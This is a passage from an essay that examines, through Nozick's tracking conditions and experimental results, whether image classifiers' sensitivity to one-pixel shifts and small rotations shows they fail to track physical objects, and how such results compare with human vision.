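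Buckner's notion of an artefact fits the shift case more closely than it fits the adversarial examples he wrote about. One of his examples is the checkerboard pattern that some image-generating networks leave in their output, which comes from the stride of a layer interacting with the data. Aliasing inside a classifier has the same origin. An aliased pattern also carries information, as a lens flare does. If the weave of a jersey is too fine for a layer's grid, it produces a coarse false pattern that might still help the network recognise knitted fabric. But the pattern's exact values also depend on how the weave lines up with the grid, which is not a property of the jersey.

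His test by intervention also applies here. Moving the picture by a pixel changes the prediction but not the object. The comparison between the two ConvNeXts showed that changing how the network samples, without changing the pictures, removes most of the failures under crop shifts. By that standard, much of the instability is an artefact of processing.

Exponential misalignment explains less about shift failures. It explains why a search through thousands of directions finds a nearby error, but a one-pixel shift is a single step in a direction fixed beforehand, and all possible shifts of a picture form a surface of only two dimensions. The size of the step is not decisive either. Even a one-pixel shift can change pixel values by more than the usual limit on pixel-wise attacks, yet most photographs keep their label when they shift. If the dimension of the set caused shift failures, pixel-wise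 training should reduce them, because it is associated with a lower dimension. In the earlier tests on handwritten digits, it instead made worst-case accuracy under shifts much lower, although nobody measured the dimension for that network.

### Rotations and lost detail

The argument from symmetry weakens as the movement grows. Most photographs are upright, so a view tilted by 30 degrees is much rarer than a level one. A large rotation also removes cues that can be useful, such as a level horizon or a vertical tree trunk. Some errors under large rotations may therefore follow real patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. A one-degree rotation changes how common a view is far less, so it resembles a small shift.

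Interpolation can also change predictions by weakening useful features. A half-pixel bilinear shift multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $k$ cycles per pixel by $\cos(\pi k)$, so a wave that takes four pixels per cycle keeps 71 per cent of its amplitude, and one that takes two pixels disappears. If a network relies on fine texture that really does predict the label, a changed prediction is partly a response to losing that evidence. Small rotations with bilinear interpolation also weaken fine detail, in patches across the image. Whole-pixel crop shifts still change predicted labels, even though they leave fine detail intact wherever the two crops overlap.

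## Does the sensitivity show that a model fails to track the physical world?

When a slight turn of the camera changes a classifier's label from correct to incorrect, the label isn't tracking the object in that picture. But this happens in a minority of pictures, and it shows little about what the network has learned in general, because an add-on that contains no information about objects can prevent most of the changes. A stable label doesn't prove that a network is tracking anything either, since a network can give the same label every time while ignoring what the picture shows.

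### The argument and who comes close to making it

Suppose a camera photographs a Tibetan terrier and then turns just far enough to move the picture by one pixel. The argument is:

1. Both pictures show the same fact, that a Tibetan terrier is in front of the camera.
2. A system that tracks this fact gives the same answer to both pictures.
3. The classifier gives different answers.
4. Therefore the classifier does not track the fact.

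The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and one-pixel tests have found pictures for which a model's answers differ. But the two pictures may not always show the same fact, and a model might track a fact without always giving the same answer.

None of the works discussed here makes the argument in this form, but some come close. In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Azulay and Weiss write that object recognition by convolutional networks "falls far short of the generalization capabilities of humans". This compares networks with people and doesn't deny that networks respond to objects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in a passage that Buckner quotes, worried that networks amount to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data" but fails on improbable inputs. They were discussing pixel-wise attacks, and the comparison fits shifts less well because a view one pixel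 to the side is about as probable as the original. Salvatore and colleagues, who also study pixel-wise attacks, describe them as "misalignment at the level of perception" between machines and people.

Others would dispute the conclusion. A changed label is simply an error by Goodfellow's preferred standard of correct behaviour. Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020) argue in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs* that people and convolutional networks can both recognise objects that have moved.

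### Do both pictures show the same fact?

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, provide a useful distinction. Let $o(x)$ be the correct label for picture $x$, as a reliable judge would give it. A change $\Delta x$ is a nuisance change if

$$o(x + \Delta x) = o(x),$$

and a semantic change if the correct label becomes different. They mention shifts as an example of a nuisance change.

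A one-pixel shift clearly should not change a classifier's answer about a dog's breed. If the task is to judge whether a ball has crossed a line, the answer stays the same when the camera turned, because the ball and the line moved together in the image, but it may change when the ball itself moved.

When a half-pixel movement turns the shirt's stripes into grey, the shirt still has stripes, but the second picture no longer contains evidence of them. In this case, a model should not be expected to give the same answer for both pictures.

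Large rotations can change the correct answer. A card that reads 6 reads 9 when someone turns it upside down, and an arrow that pointed up points down. If the camera turns upside down instead, the arrow still points up, but a close-up of it looks the same in both cases, so neither a person nor a network can tell which happened without seeing some background. A tilt of a few degrees doesn't cause this problem, because a slightly tilted 6 is still a 6.

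The argument also requires pictures that a camera could have taken. Cyclically shifted pictures and small pictures on a black canvas don't meet this requirement, so the high failure rates on the black canvas are weak evidence that a model fails to track the physical world. The lower failure rates for crop shifts are the relevant ones.

### Nozick's conditions for tracking

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives four conditions for a person $S$ to know a fact $p$:

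1. $p$ is true.
2. $S$ believes that $p$.
3. If $p$ were false, $S$ would not believe it.
4. If $p$ were true, $S$ would believe it.

A true belief tracks the truth if it meets conditions 3 and 4, which Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, calls sensitivity and adherence. Sensitivity in this sense is desirable and is unrelated to sensitivity to shifts.

Nozick borrows an example from earlier philosophers in which a driver sees a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, the driver would also have taken a copy for a barn, so the belief fails the sensitivity condition. In a region without copies, the same driver may well know that it is a barn. Whether a belief tracks a fact therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the believer. A network would presumably label a good copy "barn" too. Buckner points out that nobody designed or trained these networks to distinguish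 what a thing looks like from what it is.

Adherence requires more than that $p$ is true and $S$ believes it, because it also covers nearby situations in which $p$ is still true. Nozick illustrates this with a case from Gilbert Harman. A dictator dies, the newspapers report it, and all the media then falsely deny it. One man reads the first report and happens to miss the denials that everyone else hears. His belief is true, but he would have given it up if he had heard them, so he doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

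A classifier that gets a picture right at one crop and wrong at the next is in a similar position. Nozick wrote about people's beliefs, and none of the works discussed here applies his conditions to classifiers, but the application is straightforward. Let the top-1 prediction $f(I)$ stand in for a belief, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $N$ be a set of small crop shifts that keep the object in view. The classifier meets the adherence condition for picture $I$, as far as shifts are concerned, if

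$$f(T(I,\Delta)) = y \quad \text{for every } \Delta \in N.$$

When $N$ includes the unshifted picture, the share of pictures that pass is simply worst-case accuracy.

Shifman and Weiss instead measured how often labels changed, but their figures give a lower limit on the share of pictures labelled correctly under every shift. DINOv2 labelled 84.1 per cent of their pictures correctly, and some one-pixel shift changed the label of 6.6 per cent. Even if all the changed labels had been correct at first, at least 77.6 per cent of the pictures would still be labelled correctly under every one-pixel shift. The table repeats the calculation for larger shifts.

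| Largest shift, in pixels | Label changes under some shift | Correct under every shift, at least | As a share of correctly labelled pictures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 77.6% | 92% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 72.6% | 86% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 70.4% | 84% |
| 9 | 15.8% | 68.3% | 81% |

If one-pixel crop shifts are the test, then the argument applies to at most about one in twelve of the pictures that DINOv2 labels correctly. For those pictures it is hard to reject, because few situations could be closer to the actual one than a view shifted by one pixel.

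### Is a label a belief?

A classifier has to output a label even when the evidence is balanced. Someone who says "a Tibetan terrier, or perhaps a Lhasa apso" and then reverses the order hasn't lost a belief, because they never had a settled one. Similarly, a label that flips between near-ties shows that the output is unstable, but not that the network has lost a settled belief. This argument doesn't apply to DINOv2's large swings in the probability of "golf ball".

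The answer also depends on which fact the model is meant to track. ImageNet's categories include more than 100 dog breeds. If a shift changes the label from one breed to another, the model has failed to track the breed but may still be tracking the presence of a dog.

### Which method has to stay the same?

Nozick revised his conditions for knowledge because of a case in which a grandmother sees her grandson running about and concludes that he is well. If he were ill, her family would hide it from her, and she would still believe he was well. Nozick counts her as knowing by comparing only situations in which she forms her belief by the same method, here by looking at him.

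Barrington objects that nothing determines how precisely to describe the grandmother's method. "Looking at her grandson" and "watching her grandson run around" may lead to different verdicts on whether her belief is sensitive. The more precise the description, the less her evidence can vary. If the description is precise enough, her evidence would be the same whether or not the boy was ill, so no belief could pass the sensitivity condition.

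The same choice arises for a classifier. If the method is to run the network on this exact grid of numbers, the network gives the same label every time, so adherence is guaranteed and one-pixel failures no longer count. But the network then can't pass the sensitivity condition, because it would label the same grid "terrier" even if there were no terrier. A method that allows for both conditions has to be something like running the network on a photograph of the scene, which makes a shifted photograph a fair test.

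### Does tracking have to be perfect?

Nozick requires the person to believe $p$ "for some distance out" from the actual situation, but not in every possible situation where $p$ is true. He doesn't specify the distance. Barrington similarly describes the requirement as a causal connection that survives minor changes in circumstances.

Within that distance, however, a single failure violates the requirement. In ordinary use, "tracking" allows for some failures. A kitchen scale that sticks once in a hundred weighings still tracks weight, though not perfectly. We can likewise describe a classifier by how far the picture can move and how often the label stays right. A classifier that keeps the right label under seven of the eight one-pixel moves tracks the object better than one that keeps it under two, although both fail the strict requirement.

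There is also reason to doubt that failing the strict condition means lacking knowledge. Suppose a woman recognises a friend across the street, but wouldn't have recognised him if he had stood one step further into the shade. Most of us would still say she knows who it is. Barrington gives thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory, including some in which a belief seems to be knowledge although it doesn't track the truth. One is his belief that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock. Barrington would still believe this in the very remote situation where Socrates was thinking about it, yet he surely knows it is true. In *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia article on Nozick's book, Wolff (1998) reports another standard objection, that Nozick's account allows a person to know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $q$.

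These are objections to tracking as a definition of knowledge. The label is still unstable, but its failure to track the breed isn't enough to show that the network has no knowledge of dogs.

### Stable labels that ignore the object

Stability under shifts tests only the adherence condition, one of the two that tracking requires. A program that outputs "terrier" for every picture meets this condition for every terrier, but it fails the sensitivity condition because it would still output "terrier" if the animal were a cat.

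Real networks can ignore important changes too. To show this, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network $F$ in which every layer has an exact inverse, so a program can run it backwards and recover the picture. On ImageNet it made about as many errors as VGG19, an ordinary convolutional network (29.5 against 28.7 per cent). Its output contains as many numbers as the picture. The first 1,000, which they call $z_s$, are the scores for the labels, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They took the scores from one picture, $x_1$, and the ignored numbers from another, $x_2$, and ran the network backwards:

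$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The resulting image looks like $x_2$ but gets exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as $x_1$. This method could therefore combine the appearance of almost any object with the scores of any other. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't be inverted, but a gradient search found similar images for it, with nearly matching scores.

Image classifiers are unavoidably insensitive to some changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and a classifier gives 1,000 scores, so a typical picture can vary in about 149,500 directions without changing any score. A good classifier would be insensitive only to changes that don't matter, such as a different background, but surprisingly, the changes that leave the scores the same include replacing the object.

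Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss. Write $I(y; z)$ for the amount of information that $z$ carries about the label $y$. Since the invertible network discards nothing,

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases the first term on the right. Once a few strong cues predict the label, training does little to make the network use the remaining evidence, which can stay in $z_n$. The proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and to train the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes the evidence into the scores.

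These composite pictures do not prove that a classifier fails Nozick's sensitivity condition on ordinary photographs, because the condition concerns the nearest situations in which the classifier's label would be false. If the terrier left the room, the camera would record an empty carpet, not one constructed to get the same scores as a terrier.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used smaller changes and found that defences against pixel-wise attacks can make a network ignore too much. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Their program compares a digit with the closest example of a different digit, after allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copies parts of the difference onto the original. They showed the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, to 40 people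 and counted a change as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label.

When changes were restricted to a limited number of pixels, 55 of 100 attempts succeeded. An ordinary network gave the same label as people for 80 per cent of the successful examples, while a network designed to resist such changes did so for only 38 per cent. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended ones.

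A proof guarantees that another network labels at least 87 per cent of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12 per cent of them, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On 100 digits altered by their program, the labels matched on 63 per cent. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the right label, and people's answers show that they sometimes do.

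A network that keeps the same answer across too wide a range of changes has therefore gained adherence but lost sensitivity. One-pixel shifts don't carry this risk, because shifting a 3 by one pixel never makes it a 5. Rotations through the full circle do, since a network that gives the same label at every angle can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training on slightly shifted and rotated digits, along with pixel-wise changes, made the defended networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did. Stability under irrelevant changes seems to have reduced the networks' tendency to keep the same answer when the digit itself had changed.

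### A repair that contains no information about objects

Shifman and Weiss's crop selection method is the best evidence that the instability is separate from what a network has learned. The method selects crops using a random filter that can't distinguish one kind of object from another, yet it preserved about four fifths of the DINOv2 labels that some one-pixel crop shift would otherwise have changed.

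Most of the label changes must come from how the picture reaches DINOv2 and how the network's layers sample it. They don't show that DINOv2 couldn't recognise those objects, because random numbers could not have given it that ability.

However, the method's guarantee would hold even for a classifier with random weights, and some networks with polyphase sampling were perfectly stable under cyclic shifts before any training. Whether a network is stable is therefore poor evidence of how much it has learned.

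The alias-free transformer is a better test of whether repairs preserve correct answers, because Michaeli and Soudry counted only correct answers. It was about as accurate as the unmodified network on unshifted pictures, but many more of its correct labels stayed correct under cyclic shifts, and so met Nozick's adherence condition for those shifts. Michaeli and Soudry trained the two networks separately, though, so the networks may also have learned somewhat different things.

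In older convolutional networks, one-pixel shifts changed the predicted label more often for pictures unlike the training photographs, perhaps because the network has weaker evidence for the label in those pictures. If so, a changed label would be a sign that the network recognizes the picture poorly, and crop selection would hide that sign without improving recognition.

Internal values can drift even when the answer stays the same, but this is a weaker objection than it seems. Crop selection also prevented most of the changes in DINOv2's nearest neighbours, so those changes mostly had the same removable cause as the changed labels.

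### Do people do better?

In their 2018 paper, Azulay and Weiss placed shrunken photographs at random positions in a larger picture. People recognised them as well as before, but the networks' accuracy fell below 50 per cent when the photographs were half their original size. The comparison favours people because they can look straight at a small photograph wherever it is.

In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage. They flashed a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, to people who didn't know Korean, then flashed another letter and asked whether the two were the same. When the letter stayed in the centre but its size changed by up to a factor of ten, accuracy stayed above 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

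Moving the letters had more effect. Letters 2 degrees tall, a little more than the width of a thumb at arm's length, remained recognisable 7 degrees from the centre of vision, but accuracy with letters half a degree tall dropped significantly when they moved only 1 degree. Three native Koreans averaged over 85 per cent with the small letters at 3 degrees, so experience with the letters evidently helped, and poor eyesight away from the centre isn't the whole explanation.

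In simulations by Han and colleagues, ordinary convolutional networks trained on digits of various sizes and positions did not lose accuracy as the unfamiliar letters moved away from the centre. The networks were more tolerant than people of changes in position, but less tolerant of changes in size.

Studies disagree about how far an object can move from where a person learned it and still be recognised. Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation tolerance*, tracked the eye movements of 70 people in a series of studies. People who had learned new objects at one position recognised them with high accuracy up to 18 degrees of visual angle away. Earlier studies had found anything from almost complete tolerance over 10 degrees to none at 4 degrees.

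None of these experiments tested a shift anywhere near as small as one pixel. If a 224-pixel picture spans 10 degrees of a person's view, the 1-degree displacement that disrupted recognition of the small letters would be about 22 pixels, and 18 degrees would be about 400. People have trouble with large displacements of unfamiliar shapes shown briefly, while tiny shifts sometimes make networks fail on categories they trained on extensively.

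People also have trouble with rotation. Upside-down faces are hard to recognise and upside-down text is slow to read, although a tilt of a few degrees rarely matters in everyday life.

Our eyes are never completely still, so the image on the retina constantly shifts slightly. The brain can combine many of these images, and it also has signals about the eyes' own movements. *Motor-related signals support localization invariance for stable visual perception* reports that people misjudged the positions of test probes when an experiment in darkness separated the movement signals from the images. These errors were about location, not identity, but the result suggests that human stability depends partly on information that a network processing a single picture doesn't have. A fairer comparison might combine the network's predictions for several shifted copies of the picture by voting.

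People and convolutional networks also seem to differ in their internal processing. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* reports that tolerance of image transformations increases from lower to higher visual areas in people, but decreases from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. Azulay and Weiss likewise found that one-pixel shifts disturb deeper layers more.

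If people also changed their answers after tiny shifts, the networks' errors would still be errors, because human performance isn't the standard of correctness. But we could no longer take one changed answer to show a general failure to track objects, unless we were willing to say the same of people. The experiment with Korean letters already gives some reason to reject that inference. A viewer who fails to match a small letter that has moved by 1 degree has lost track of it under those conditions, but we wouldn't conclude that the viewer has no grasp of letters.

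### From a label to what a model knows

If a small crop shift turns a label from right to wrong while the object stays fully in view, that label fails to track the physical world. The representation behind the label may still contain the relevant information. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, whose output determines the picture exactly, so the information is always there even if the class scores don't depend on it. They also trained such a network to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, one with ten times the radius of the other. The network was 100 per cent accurate, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its classification. A separate classifier that used only the outputs left out of the first classification didn't have this fault.

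Containing the information is a low standard, since the raw pixels meet it too. A representation should also make the information easy to use, and by that standard a changed nearest neighbour is a weakness for a search program. But not every change in the representation is a fault, because a representation that records where the terrier is has to change when the terrier moves across the picture.

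Sensitivity to small shifts and rotations is least informative about a model's wider knowledge, such as whether it has learned that objects don't change when a camera turns. An image classifier processes each picture separately, and nothing in its input indicates that two pictures show the same scene, so it can't apply such knowledge even if it has it. A vision-language model might correctly explain that turning a camera doesn't change a dog's breed and still name different breeds in two shifted photographs. Similarly, a person looking at an optical illusion may see one line as longer than another even after measuring them and finding them equal. To test for this knowledge, researchers would have to give a model both photographs together and ask whether the dog had changed.
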